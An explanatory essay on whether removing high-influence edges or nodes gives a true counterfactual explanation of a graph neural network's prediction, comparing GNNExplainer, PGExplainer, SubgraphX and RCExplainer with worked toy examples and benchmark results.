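# Whether removing influential edges or nodes gives a true counterfactual explanation of a graph neural network

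## Graph neural networks, influence scores and counterfactuals

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph: a set of nodes, such as atoms, people or scientific papers, and the edges that connect them, such as chemical bonds, friendships or citations. Typical tasks are predicting whether a molecule is toxic or which topic a paper belongs to. A GNN outputs a prediction without an explanation, and since about 2019 researchers have built many methods that explain a prediction by picking out the edges or nodes that influenced it most. Their influence may or may not support the counterfactual claim that the model would have predicted something else without them. Whether it does depends on how GNNs compute and on how "influence" and "a different prediction" are defined.

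### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs in use work by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out the general form of this scheme and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) divides each layer into three steps: the layer computes a message along every edge, aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, and uses the result to update that node's representation.

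Three nodes in a row, A–B–C, start with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. In a simple layer, each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. B adds 1 and 4 to its 2 and becomes 7, while A becomes 3 and C becomes 6. A second layer does the same with the new numbers, which takes A from 3 to 10. Part of that 10 is C's original 4, which reached A through B. Deleting the edge between B and C and running both layers again leaves A at 6 instead of 10, even though the deleted edge does not touch A.

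A real GNN uses vectors instead of single numbers, transforms them with learned weight matrices, and then applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. As in the toy example, a node's vector after L layers depends only on the part of the graph within L steps of it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, distinguish two tasks. In node classification, the model uses each node's final vector to label that node. In graph classification, a readout step pools the vectors of all nodes, for instance by summing them, and the model labels the whole graph. In both tasks, the model outputs one number per class, either raw (a logit) or rescaled into a probability, and predicts the class with the highest number. The class score is the number for the class that the GNN predicted on the intact graph.

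Three types of layer come up again and again:

- GCN (graph convolutional network), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced, divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. A node's degree is its number of edges, here including a loop to itself.
- GIN (graph isomorphism network), from Xu and colleagues, takes a plain sum over the neighbours, adds the node's own vector and passes the total through a small neural network.
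- GAT (graph attention network), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes an attention weight for each neighbour from the features of the two nodes, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 over the neighbourhood, and takes the weighted sum.

Deleting an edge in a GIN layer leaves the other messages arriving at a node unchanged, but in GCN and GAT layers it can change their weights, because each weight depends on which other edges are present. The layers also preserve different information about a node's neighbours. Xu and colleagues show that a sum preserves the number of neighbours of each kind, whereas a mean preserves only their proportions and so gives the same result for two identical neighbours as for four.

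### Three kinds of influence score

An influence score is any number used to rank edges or nodes by their importance to a prediction. One such score is the gradient. Every edge is given a weight of 1, which multiplies the messages sent along it, and the gradient for an edge is the rate at which the class score changes as that edge's weight moves slightly away from 1. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes the gradients for all edges at once, so they take little computation. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in their survey of explanation methods, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, warn that gradients measure sensitivity, which is not the same as importance, and give little information where the output is nearly flat.

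To measure an edge's removal effect, one deletes the edge entirely instead of changing it slightly, runs the trained model again and records the drop in the class score. This method, also called occlusion, requires one run of the model per edge.

The remaining kind does the reverse, keeping only a chosen subgraph and checking how well the original prediction holds. If the subgraph still gets the original class, it is called a sufficient subgraph, or a factual explanation. Trying every candidate is infeasible because a graph with M edges has 2^M of them, as Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. A graph with 25 edges has more than 33 million. Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer and many later methods therefore learn an edge mask, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and then apply a threshold to select edges.

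These scores can disagree completely, even on a tiny graph. Suppose a target node has four neighbours. Two are red and each sends 3 units of red; one is green and sends 4 units of green; one is blue and sends 1 unit of blue. The network sums each colour and computes

class score = min(red, 3) + min(green, 2) + blue,

and it predicts "yes" whenever the score is above 2.5. (A few ReLU units are enough to build such caps.) On the intact graph the score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

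| Edge to | Gradient | Removal effect | Class score if only this edge remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| either red neighbour | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| the green neighbour | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| the blue neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The blue edge ranks first by gradient, because both caps are already exceeded and blue is the only colour for which a slight change still affects the output. The green edge ranks first by removal effect, because nothing else in the graph can supply its two points. Neither edge preserves the "yes" when kept by itself, but a single red edge does, even though its gradient and removal effect are both zero. All three rankings are correct, but they measure different things, so a request for "the most important edge" is ambiguous.

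### A drop, a flip and a minimal flip

A counterfactual explanation has the form "had X been absent, the prediction would have differed". Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022) define it in *CF-GNNExplainer* as the smallest change to the graph that makes the model predict another class, and their method searches for small edge deletions. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, distinguish it from a factual explanation, which is a subgraph on which the predicted class stays the same. For them, a counterfactual explanation is an edited graph that differs minimally from the original, remains plausible, and gets a different class.

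However, "would have differed" can mean several things. The weakest is that the class score drops. A stronger meaning is that the predicted class changes, which is called a flip. A still stronger one is that the flip is minimal, meaning that deleting only some of the same edges or nodes would not have caused it. A deletion counterfactual is a set of edges or nodes whose removal flips the prediction.

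A deletion can greatly lower the predicted class's score without changing the prediction, and a smaller drop can change it. With two classes, the model predicts whichever has a probability above 0.5. A deletion that lowers the class score from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves the prediction unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the prediction with a drop a third of the size. The outcome depends on the size of the drop relative to the score's distance from the boundary, and an influence score measures only the drop. With three or more classes, the prediction can change without any drop. For example, the predicted class can stay at 0.40 while a second class rises from 0.35 to 0.45 at the expense of a third.

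The comparison by Villia and colleagues contains a real case of this. On Tree-Cycles, a two-class test set described below, the method D4Explainer, which can add edges as well as delete them, flipped the prediction for every node, with an average fall in probability of only 0.198. CF-GNNExplainer flipped 38.7% of the nodes, with an average fall of 0.984 where it succeeded. Ranked by drop, the second method wins easily; by flips, it loses just as clearly. (A small average fall can flip a two-class prediction only if the model was not very sure of it to begin with.)

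An edit that flips the prediction is not necessarily minimal. In the coloured toy graph, deleting all four edges takes the score to 0 and flips the "yes", but deleting only the two red edges and the blue one is enough, since it leaves a score of 2, which is below the threshold. Restoring either red edge would raise the score to 5, and restoring the blue one would raise it to 3, so every edge in the set is needed and the set is minimal. The two red edges and the green one also form a minimal set. Villia and colleagues measure minimality as the share of subsets of an edit that leave the prediction unchanged, so a high value means few unnecessary changes. D4Explainer's edits on BA-Shapes, another standard test set, averaged 34.9 edges and scored 0.000. Practically any part of these edits would have flipped the prediction, so a reader who took all 35 edges as the reason for it would be badly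 misled.

Most work on influence evaluates an explanation by how much the class score falls when the explanation is removed. The usual measure, deletion fidelity, is the average fall over many predictions after removing the whole explanation and rerunning the model. Papers mostly call this Fidelity+ and use Fidelity− for the opposite test, in which only the explanation remains and a small fall is good. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats Fidelity+ as a measure of how necessary an explanation is and Fidelity− as a measure of how sufficient it is. Larger deletions tend to lower the score more, so a fair comparison has to hold size fixed. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does this by comparing methods at matched sparsity.

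An average drop in probability can hide whether any prediction flipped, which is what matters for a counterfactual. The two deletions above lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 and from 0.55 to 0.45, so deletion fidelity is 0.20. Only the second deletion flips the prediction, although it contributes less to the average. Yuan and colleagues describe a second version of Fidelity+ that uses the change in accuracy instead of probability, and this version does respond to flips. Lucic and colleagues use "fidelity" differently, for the share of predictions that stay the same after the edit, so lower values are better in their tables.

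### Facts about the model and facts about the world

In medicine and economics, counterfactual outcomes are hard to obtain. A patient either takes the drug or does not, and, as Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, we observe only the outcome of the treatment each individual received, so the other outcome has to be inferred. With a trained GNN, the counterfactual output can be computed instead of estimated, because the weights are fixed and anyone with access to the model can run it on the edited graph. This first requires deciding what "removing" an edge means, since deleting it from the graph and only blocking its message can give different results.

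The rerun establishes a fact about the model. Suppose a GNN predicts that a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes genetic mutations, but predicts the opposite when one of the molecule's chemical groups is removed. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) opens with an edit of this type. The two predictions show how the GNN classifies two graphs, but a chemist would have to determine whether the second graph is a stable molecule and whether it would be harmless to bacteria in a dish. If the GNN has learned an accidental pattern in its training data, the counterfactual can describe the GNN correctly and still be wrong about the chemistry.

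The credit example of Guo and colleagues has the same gap. In it, an explanation tells a rejected applicant which changes, for instance in transaction relationships, would have led to approval. Deleting an edge in the bank's data shows what the model would have decided, but not whether the applicant can undo the transaction or would be a better risk without it. Lucic and colleagues likewise say that users should treat their method's suggestions as candidate changes, because what a person can do depends on the setting.

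### The usual test data

To test explanations against a known answer, researchers build graphs with a planted motif, a small pattern that determines the label. Two such datasets for node classification come from Ying and colleagues. BA-Shapes is a single graph of 700 nodes. They generated a random network of 300 nodes with the Barabási–Albert (BA) model, then attached 80 five-node "houses" and added some random edges. The task is to tell whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside all of them. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached, and the task is to tell whether a node belongs to a ring.

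Tree-Cycles and BA-Shapes differ greatly in density. For the three-layer GCNs that Lucic and colleagues trained, the neighbourhood that can affect a node's prediction contains about 19 edges on average in Tree-Cycles and about 1,106 in BA-Shapes, so finding the right edge to delete requires a much larger search in BA-Shapes.

The standard synthetic dataset for graph classification is BA-2motifs, which Luo and colleagues introduced. It has 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each. Half have a house attached to a random base, the other half have a five-node ring attached instead, and the motif determines the class. A house is a five-node ring with one extra edge across it. The task is easy for a GNN, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports 100% test accuracy with a three-layer GIN.

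The usual real-world counterpart is Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues call it MUTAG, and *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses both names. Carbon rings carrying an NO2 or NH2 group are known to be mutagenic. Carbon rings occur in both classes, so Luo and colleagues treat the NO2 and NH2 groups as the motifs. They scored explanations only on mutagenic molecules because non-mutagenic ones have no motif of their own.

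In all these datasets, the motif serves as the correct explanation, and an explanation method does well if it ranks the motif's edges at the top. But the motif reflects how the labels were generated, which is again a fact about the data. A GNN may predict every label correctly while responding to only part of a motif, and deleting the other motif edges will then not change its prediction.

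## The view that strong influence marks a counterfactual

Ying and colleagues stated this view in the paper that introduced GNNExplainer. A GNN predicts a node's class from the node's computation graph, the part of the graph close enough to send it messages. If removing another node from the computation graph strongly lowers the probability of the prediction, they write, that other node is a good counterfactual explanation. Likewise, if removing an edge strongly lowers the probability, "the absence of that edge is a good counterfactual explanation". The passage sets no threshold for "strongly" and does not require the predicted class to change.

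Luo and colleagues, who introduced a successor called PGExplainer, apply the idea to individual edges. They include an edge in the explanation if removing it dramatically changes the prediction, and otherwise treat it as irrelevant. *A Model-Agnostic Graph Neural Network for Integrating Local and Global Information* (2023) repeats this rule for what it calls influential edges, whose removal significantly decreases the prediction probability. Luo and colleagues also apply the idea to whole explanations when they warn that PGExplainer could help attackers, because disturbing the subgraphs it extracts significantly changes the GNN's predictions.

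There is a good argument for this view. A GNN's prediction for a node depends only on the node's computation graph, so the explanation must lie inside that graph. Ying and colleagues describe their method as denoising, with a few pathways carrying useful information and many others diluting it. Luo and colleagues express the same idea as a sum, in which the input graph is the explanation plus a remainder of "task-irrelevant" edges. If that division is correct, deleting the explanation seems to give a counterfactual, because it leaves the model with nothing relevant to base its prediction on. The argument therefore depends on whether the edges that a method leaves out really are irrelevant.

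In at least one simple model, deleting the edges that an explainer selects as important always flips the prediction. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-class GNN with a single linear layer and no constant term. Each neighbour adds a fixed amount to the logit, and the model predicts "+" when the total is above zero. The paper proves that the subgraph with the highest value on GNNExplainer's objective contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. Suppose three edges contribute +2, +1 and −1.5, for a total of +1.5. The best subgraph keeps the first two, and deleting them leaves −1.5, which flips the prediction. Deleting the selected edges flips any "+" prediction in this model, because the remaining contributions cannot add up to more than zero. The explanation need not be minimal, since deleting the +2 edge alone would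 have been enough in this example. The proof does not cover real GNNs, which have several layers with non-linear functions between them.

### How GNNExplainer selects edges

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph G_S that has high mutual information with the prediction. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty, and mutual information measures how much one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Leaving aside node features, which the method can also select, the objective is

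maximise MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S),

where Y is the class label and the last term is the uncertainty that remains when the GNN receives only G_S. The trained GNN is fixed, so H(Y) is a constant, and maximising the mutual information amounts to minimising H(Y | G = G_S), the conditional entropy.

Ying and colleagues say that minimising entropy in effect maximises the probability of the original prediction. But entropy is low whenever the GNN is confident, whichever class it predicts. With two classes, a subgraph that gives the original class a probability of 0.90 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one that gives it a probability of 0.05 has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. Minimising entropy alone would therefore favour the second subgraph, even though it reverses the prediction. GNNExplainer's final loss removes this problem.

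Since there are too many subgraphs to try, GNNExplainer learns an edge mask, and Ying and colleagues read its weights as probabilities. Each edge appears in a random subgraph with a probability equal to its weight, independently of the other edges, and the aim becomes to minimise the average conditional entropy over these random subgraphs:

minimise E[H(Y | G = G_S)].

They then replace the average of the entropies with the entropy at the average graph, H(Y | G = E[G_S]). The average graph includes every edge, scaled by its weight, so a single run of the GNN is enough to compute the value.

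Ying and colleagues justify this replacement with Jensen's inequality, which they write gives an upper bound under a convexity assumption. However, for a convex function the value at the mean lies at or below the mean of the values, so the replacement is a lower bound on the average that they want to minimise. It would be an upper bound if the entropy were concave. Lowering a lower bound does not force the average down, as lowering an upper bound far enough would. Suppose that the loss is a convex function of an edge's weight, equal to 1 when the edge is fully present or absent and 0 when it has half its weight. At a weight of 0.5 the average graph has a loss of 0, but both of the graphs that can actually occur have a loss of 1.

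Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks, a fact from which a separate objection to the view also starts. They rely instead on their finding that minimising the objective with regularisation often leads to a local minimum that corresponds to a high-quality explanation. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022) adapts the derivation to search for neurons whose removal should change the prediction. It also states that the convexity assumption does not hold and relies on good experimental results.

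The wrong direction does little harm if every weight ends up close to 0 or 1. The random draw then gives practically the same subgraph every time, so the average graph is practically that subgraph and the two quantities are nearly equal. GNNExplainer encourages this with a penalty that is highest for weights of 0.5. He and colleagues calculate that this penalty has no effect on average at the start of training, when the weights average 0.5. Once a weight moves up or down, the penalty pushes it further the same way. A second penalty, on the sum of the weights, keeps the explanation small.

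GNNExplainer uses gradient descent to minimise its final loss, the cross-entropy −log P(original class | masked graph). In the conference version of their paper, Ying and colleagues describe this loss only as a computationally efficient version of the objective. In the later version, they add that it suits users who ask why the model predicts a certain class.

*Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) shows that the switch to cross-entropy is more than a shortcut. It studies an information-based objective that favours subgraphs that reveal much about the label and little about the input graph. When the graph determines the label, an explainer can reach the optimum with a code, such as one fixed pattern of edges for each class, that reveals the label and nothing else about the graph. Cross-entropy prevents this because the GNN itself must assign the right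 class to the subgraph.

GNNExplainer's last step drops the edges with low weights. Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to that of the planted motif on synthetic data and to 10 on real data. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper called the threshold arbitrary and saw no justification for the chosen sizes. The threshold can also undo what the training achieved. In a layer that sums its messages, ten similar edges with weights of 0.4 together carry as much as four edges at full weight, but a cut at 0.5 deletes all ten. One has to run the GNN on the selected subgraph even to know whether it still gets the original class.

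### The loss covers only what the method keeps

In this procedure, GNNExplainer never runs the GNN on the graph that remains after the explanation is removed, which is the graph the counterfactual passage is about. Ying and colleagues introduce that passage with "For example", directly after saying that mutual information quantifies the change in the prediction when the computation graph is limited to the explanation. Limiting a graph to some of its edges is the opposite of removing those edges, so a result for one does not carry over to the other. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly describes the mutual-information objective as capturing sufficiency, and contrasts it with CF-GNNExplainer, whose goal is to flip the prediction.

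In the coloured toy graph, the single edge that best preserves the "yes" is red, but deleting it from the intact graph does not change the class score. In Luo and colleagues' sum, training makes the explanation sufficient but does not ensure that the remainder is irrelevant.

The original evaluations could not expose this gap because both papers scored the edge rankings against planted motifs without testing any deletions. Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, a binary tree with 3-by-3 grids attached. Luo and colleagues report a further improvement of up to 24.7% for PGExplainer on graph classification. These results are good reasons to think that the methods find the patterns behind the labels. They also fit the view, since deleting the motif should change a GNN's prediction if the GNN relies only on the motif.

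### How PGExplainer and SubgraphX select subgraphs

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction, whereas PGExplainer trains one small neural network to score edges for many predictions. The network scores each edge using the GNN's vectors for the edge's two end nodes and, in node classification, the vector for the target node. To train this network, PGExplainer turns the scores into probabilities, samples nearly binary masks from them, runs the GNN on the resulting subgraphs and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy with the original prediction. The top-ranked edges form the explanation. Once trained, PGExplainer can explain a new graph without further training, and Luo and colleagues found it to be up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer.

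PGExplainer averages the loss over sampled subgraphs, so it does not need the step that Ying and colleagues justified with Jensen's inequality. It shares the other limitation, however, because its loss also depends only on the subgraphs it keeps, so Luo and colleagues' rule about removing an edge motivates the method but is not part of its training.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduced SubgraphX, which comes much closer to testing removal. It starts from the whole graph and prunes nodes step by step, using a tree search to decide which connected subgraphs to explore. It scores each candidate by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The candidate subgraph is one player, and each nearby node outside it is another. SubgraphX samples groups of these other nodes, computes

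f(group with the candidate) − f(group without it),

where f is the predicted probability, and averages the differences. To leave nodes out, it sets their features to zero and keeps the edges in place.

Each difference in the exact Shapley formula is the effect of removing the subgraph, but most of these removals start from a graph that already lacks other nodes. Removal from the intact graph has a weight of one divided by the number of players, or one tenth when there are ten players. A subgraph can therefore have a high Shapley value because it matters much more when other parts are missing, even if removing it from the intact graph changes the prediction little.

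Still, measuring removals helps when removal is the test. On 50 molecules with about 25 nodes each, SubgraphX reached a deletion fidelity of 0.55, against 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. But it was much slower, taking 78 seconds per molecule compared with 16 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer, which first needed 362 seconds of training. Deletion fidelity is an average drop, so the 0.55 does not show how many predictions flipped.

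### Measured removals and sets of edges

Read literally, the passage in GNNExplainer is about the measured effects of removal, and it is largely right about them. If someone deletes an edge and reruns the GNN, the drop in probability is itself a counterfactual fact about the model. If the predicted class also changes, the edge is by definition a deletion counterfactual, and a minimal one because a single edge has no smaller part to delete.

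Measuring the effect of removing each edge on its own takes few enough runs of the model that indirect scores are unnecessary. An average neighbourhood needs about 20 runs in Tree-Cycles and about 1,100 in BA-Shapes. But the BA-Shapes neighbourhood contains about 611,000 pairs of edges, and far more sets of three or four. The dispute is therefore about whether a gradient or a learned mask can predict the effect of a removal that nobody has carried out, and whether the scores of single edges can predict the effect of removing a set.

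Ying and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt the second inference. They note that in some tasks an edge is important only when another path forms a cycle with it. The edge and the path predict the label only when considered together, so their joint contribution is not a linear combination of their individual contributions. Yuan and colleagues also hold that the importance of a subgraph does not follow directly from the importance of its nodes and edges, which is why SubgraphX scores whole subgraphs.

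GNNExplainer's random subgraphs include each edge independently, which fits poorly with the remark about cycles. The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the threshold also raised this point, giving the example of an explanation that needs either the edges a–b and b–c or the edges a–d and d–c. Independent probabilities cannot express "one route or the other". If all four edges have probability 0.5, each route is complete in only a quarter of the random subgraphs, and 56% contain neither route in full.

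## The argument from non-convexity

Two years after GNNExplainer, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* that identifying an influential subgraph usually does not give a counterfactual explanation. They say most explanation methods pick out a subgraph that correlates highly with the prediction, but removing it does not necessarily change the prediction because of "the high non-convexity of GNNs". They make this claim in one sentence of the introduction and repeat it almost word for word in their review of earlier work. Most of the paper presents their remedy, RCExplainer, which optimises the effect of removal directly.

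### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Existing methods select a subgraph that correlates highly with the prediction.
2. GNNs are highly non-convex.
3. In a highly non-convex model, removing a subgraph that correlates highly with the prediction need not change the prediction.
4. Therefore, removing the selected subgraph need not change the prediction.
5. In practice, removing it usually leaves the prediction unchanged.
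6. Therefore, the explanations are usually not counterfactual.

Bajaj and colleagues leave steps 3 and 5 implicit. They give no proof, example or citation for the link between non-convexity and removal, and they do not report how often removal fails.

For GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, "correlation" amounts to sufficiency. Removing a sufficient subgraph does not always change the prediction, as the red edges in the coloured toy graph prove. Measuring how often it does requires deleting many explanations and counting how many predictions change.

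The appeal to non-convexity is harder to assess, because Bajaj and colleagues do not say which function of which variable they mean. They could mean the class score as a function of the edges, but convexity concerns the values between two inputs, and an edge is either present or absent, so this reading requires fractional edge weights. They could also mean the class score as a function of the graph's embedding, the vector that represents the whole graph, or an explanation method's loss as a function of its mask. Whether the class score is convex can also depend on whether it is a logit or a probability. In the one-layer linear model that He, Rafiey and colleagues analysed, the logit is linear in the edge weights and therefore convex, while the probability is not convex. Deleting the selected edges still flips every "+" prediction in that model.

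Other papers relate non-convexity to problems other than whether a deletion flips a prediction. Ying and colleagues treat it as an obstacle to optimising the edge mask. In *GNNX-BENCH*, an independent comparison of explanation methods, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) attribute differences between explanations from different random seeds to the non-convexity of the explainer's own loss. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) introduces RCExplainer by stating that GNNs are highly non-convex, so input noise easily affects their explanations.

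Guo and colleagues agree that highly correlated subgraphs can mislead, but they attribute this to spurious correlation. In their example, a molecule is mutagenic mainly because it contains a nitrobenzene group, a carbon ring carrying an NO2 group. Certain other bonds often occur with this group in the dataset, so explanation methods tend to include them too. This could happen even in a linear model. It is also a milder fault, because an explanation that contains both the nitrobenzene bonds and the extra ones isn't minimal, but deleting all of it may still flip the prediction.

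### How RCExplainer finds decision regions

RCExplainer begins with the GNN's decision boundaries between classes. Bajaj and colleagues split the GNN into convolution layers, which turn a graph into an embedding of d numbers, and fully connected layers, which turn the embedding into a score for each class. The method analyses only the decision boundaries of the fully connected layers, and it requires piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU.

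A network with such activations divides the embedding space into pieces, and within each piece every logit is a linear function of the embedding. The border between two classes therefore consists of flat parts, each belonging to a hyperplane

w·x + b = 0,

where x is a point in the embedding space. Bajaj and colleagues call these hyperplanes linear decision boundaries. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so RCExplainer works with a sample. For a training graph with embedding α, let m(α) be the margin between the highest class score and the second highest. Then

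w = the gradient of m at α, and b = m(α) − w·α.

The function B(x) = w·x + b equals the margin everywhere in the linear piece that contains α, so the two classes tie wherever B is zero in that piece. Outside the piece, B is only an extrapolation and may differ from the margin.

Together, the sampled boundaries cut the space into convex polytopes, which are flat-sided regions that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. RCExplainer looks for a polytope that holds many training graphs predicted as class c and very few predicted as anything else. It starts without boundaries and adds one at a time, always choosing the one with the smallest value of

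(class-c graphs lost + ε) / (graphs of other classes shut out),

where ε is a small constant that separates candidates that lose no class-c graphs. A boundary that shuts out 40 wrong graphs and loses 2 right ones has a ratio of about 0.05, so it beats one that shuts out 50 and loses 10, whose ratio is 0.2. The search ends when the region holds no more wrong graphs than it would with all the sampled boundaries in place. RCExplainer then sets aside the class-c graphs inside the region and repeats the search on the others until none remain. The search is greedy because finding the best set of boundaries is NP-hard.

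Bajaj and colleagues sampled 50 boundaries per class. On BA-Community, a dataset that joins two BA-Shapes graphs, deletion fidelity improved as they raised the number of boundaries from 10 to 50, then levelled off. They want regions that cover many graphs because a shared boundary is less likely to reflect noise in a single graph.

### One loss for the kept edges and one for the remainder

The next step is to train a small neural network, similar to the one in PGExplainer, that gives each edge a probability M of belonging to the explanation. Edges with M above 0.5 form the explanation.

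During training, the GNN runs on two weighted copies of each graph. One copy has edge weights M and stands for the kept edges; the other has weights 1 − M and stands for the remainder. Write B_i(G), B_i(kept) and B_i(rest) for the values of boundary i at the embeddings of the intact graph and the two copies. With σ for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, the losses are

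L_same = average over i of σ(−B_i(G) · B_i(kept)),

L_opp = minimum over i of σ(B_i(G) · B_i(rest)).

L_same is small when the kept edges put the embedding on the same side of every boundary as the intact graph, and so inside the same region. L_opp is small as soon as the remainder lies across at least one boundary, since crossing one side is enough to leave a polytope. The full loss is

λ L_same + (1 − λ) L_opp + β · (size of the mask) + μ · (entropy of the mask).

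The last two terms are the same penalties that GNNExplainer uses. L_opp is the new ingredient, with no counterpart in GNNExplainer or PGExplainer.

A small example shows what it changes. Suppose that the embedding has two dimensions, and that the logits are 2x₁ for "mutagenic" and x₂ + 1 for "non-mutagenic". A molecule with the embedding α = (2, 1) has logits of 4 and 2, so its margin is 2. The gradient of the margin is w = (2, −1), and b = 2 − (4 − 1) = −1. The boundary is therefore 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0, with "mutagenic" on the positive side. Now compare two candidate explanations, P and Q:

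| | Kept edges: embedding | B | L_same | Remainder: embedding | B | L_opp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.05 | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.88 |
| Q | (1.25, 0.5) | 1 | 0.12 | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.12 |

A method that scores only the kept edges ranks P above Q, but deleting P leaves the molecule classified as mutagenic, while deleting Q flips the prediction. With λ = 0.1, the value Bajaj and colleagues used for graph classification, the two losses combine to 0.80 for P and 0.12 for Q, so training favours Q.

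Leaving the region does not necessarily change the prediction, although it does when there are two classes and one true boundary. The search can produce several regions for one class, so the remaining graph may leave one region and enter another with the same prediction. It may also cross an extrapolated part of a hyperplane, where no class border exists. Once trained, the network that selects edges takes about 0.01 seconds per graph, and it does not check the boundaries or run the GNN on the remaining graph. Running the GNN once more on that graph would show whether the deletion changed the prediction.

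With more than two classes, the edges that must be removed to change the prediction also depend on which class it changes to. Bajaj and colleagues built a three-class dataset in which every graph contains two motifs and each pair of classes shares one motif. For a graph of the first class, they trained RCExplainer against only the boundary with the second class, and it selected the motif that the second class lacks. It selected the other motif when they trained it against the boundary with the third class.

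### A convex region does not make the score convex

The regions are convex in the embedding space, but this convexity does not carry over to the edges. In a path C–B–A, for example, C's signal has to cross both edges to reach A. Suppose the embedding is a single number equal to the product of the two edge weights, x = uv. The region x ≤ 0.1 is convex in the embedding space. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give x = 0, which is inside the region, but the weights halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), give x = 0.25, which is outside. If x is also the class score, the score is not convex in the edge weights either, because its value at the halfway point is above the average of its values at the two ends.

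RCExplainer therefore does not change the GNN's non-convexity. Any gain in counterfactual quality must come from the loss on the graph left after removal, the decision boundaries shared across graphs, or the training procedure. Good results would show that RCExplainer works, but not that non-convexity caused other methods to fail.

### The experiments

Bajaj and colleagues compared RCExplainer with five earlier methods on GCNs with three convolution layers. For graph classification, they used BA-2motifs, Mutagenicity and NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds from an anti-cancer screen. The GCNs reached test accuracies of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.84. The main measure was deletion fidelity, averaged over 10 runs and compared at equal sparsity, which is the share of edges left after deletion. For methods that do not rank edges, they could match sparsity only approximately. The plots cover sparsities from 75%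 to 95%. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 31 bonds, so the largest deletions remove about eight bonds and the smallest remove one or two.

RCExplainer had the highest fidelity at every level of sparsity. CF-GNNExplainer did best among the earlier methods, which Bajaj and colleagues expected because it also optimises the effect of deletion. SubgraphX did much worse than in its original evaluation, which zeroed node features instead of blocking messages along edges. The ranking supports a modest version of the argument, that methods trained on what remains after deletion cause larger drops than methods trained only on the kept edges.

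To test the role of the boundaries, Bajaj and colleagues built a variant called RCExp-NoLDB. It has the same edge-selecting network, but its loss is designed only to raise the probability of the original class on the kept edges and lower it on the remainder. RCExplainer clearly beat it, and they conclude that the boundaries make the explanations more faithful. But the variant's loss also has a different shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries. If P is the probability of the original class on the remainder, the second term of the variant's loss is −η / log P, where η is a constant. This equals 9.5η at P = 0.9, 1.4η at P = 0.5 and 0.4η at P = 0.1. Most of the fall in the loss therefore comes before a two-class prediction flips, which leaves little incentive to make it flip. A better control would have kept the sigmoid losses and given each graph only its own boundary.

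Fidelity also depended on how the two losses were weighted. On BA-2motifs, it was highest with λ = 0.1 and lowest with λ = 0.9, which gives L_opp very little weight. For node classification, Bajaj and colleagues set λ to 0.85, favouring sufficiency, and compared the methods by how well they recovered planted motifs. RCExplainer did extremely well, with an AUC between 0.993 and 0.998 on the four datasets, where AUC is the probability that a random motif edge ranks above a random other edge. This comparison does not test what happens when the edges are deleted.

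One example from Bajaj and colleagues comes close to a testable counterfactual. In a mutagenic molecule with two NO2 groups, RCExplainer gave the highest weights to the bonds that join the groups to carbon. They write that cutting those bonds, which would detach both groups, would push the prediction towards "non-mutagenic", but they do not report the prediction after the cut.

### From drops in confidence to flips

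Bajaj and colleagues define the task as finding a small set of edges whose removal causes the largest drop in confidence. They measured deletion fidelity only on graphs with the positive label, such as mutagenic molecules, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many predictions flipped. Their standard for a counterfactual is therefore a large drop in confidence, as in the GNNExplainer passage.

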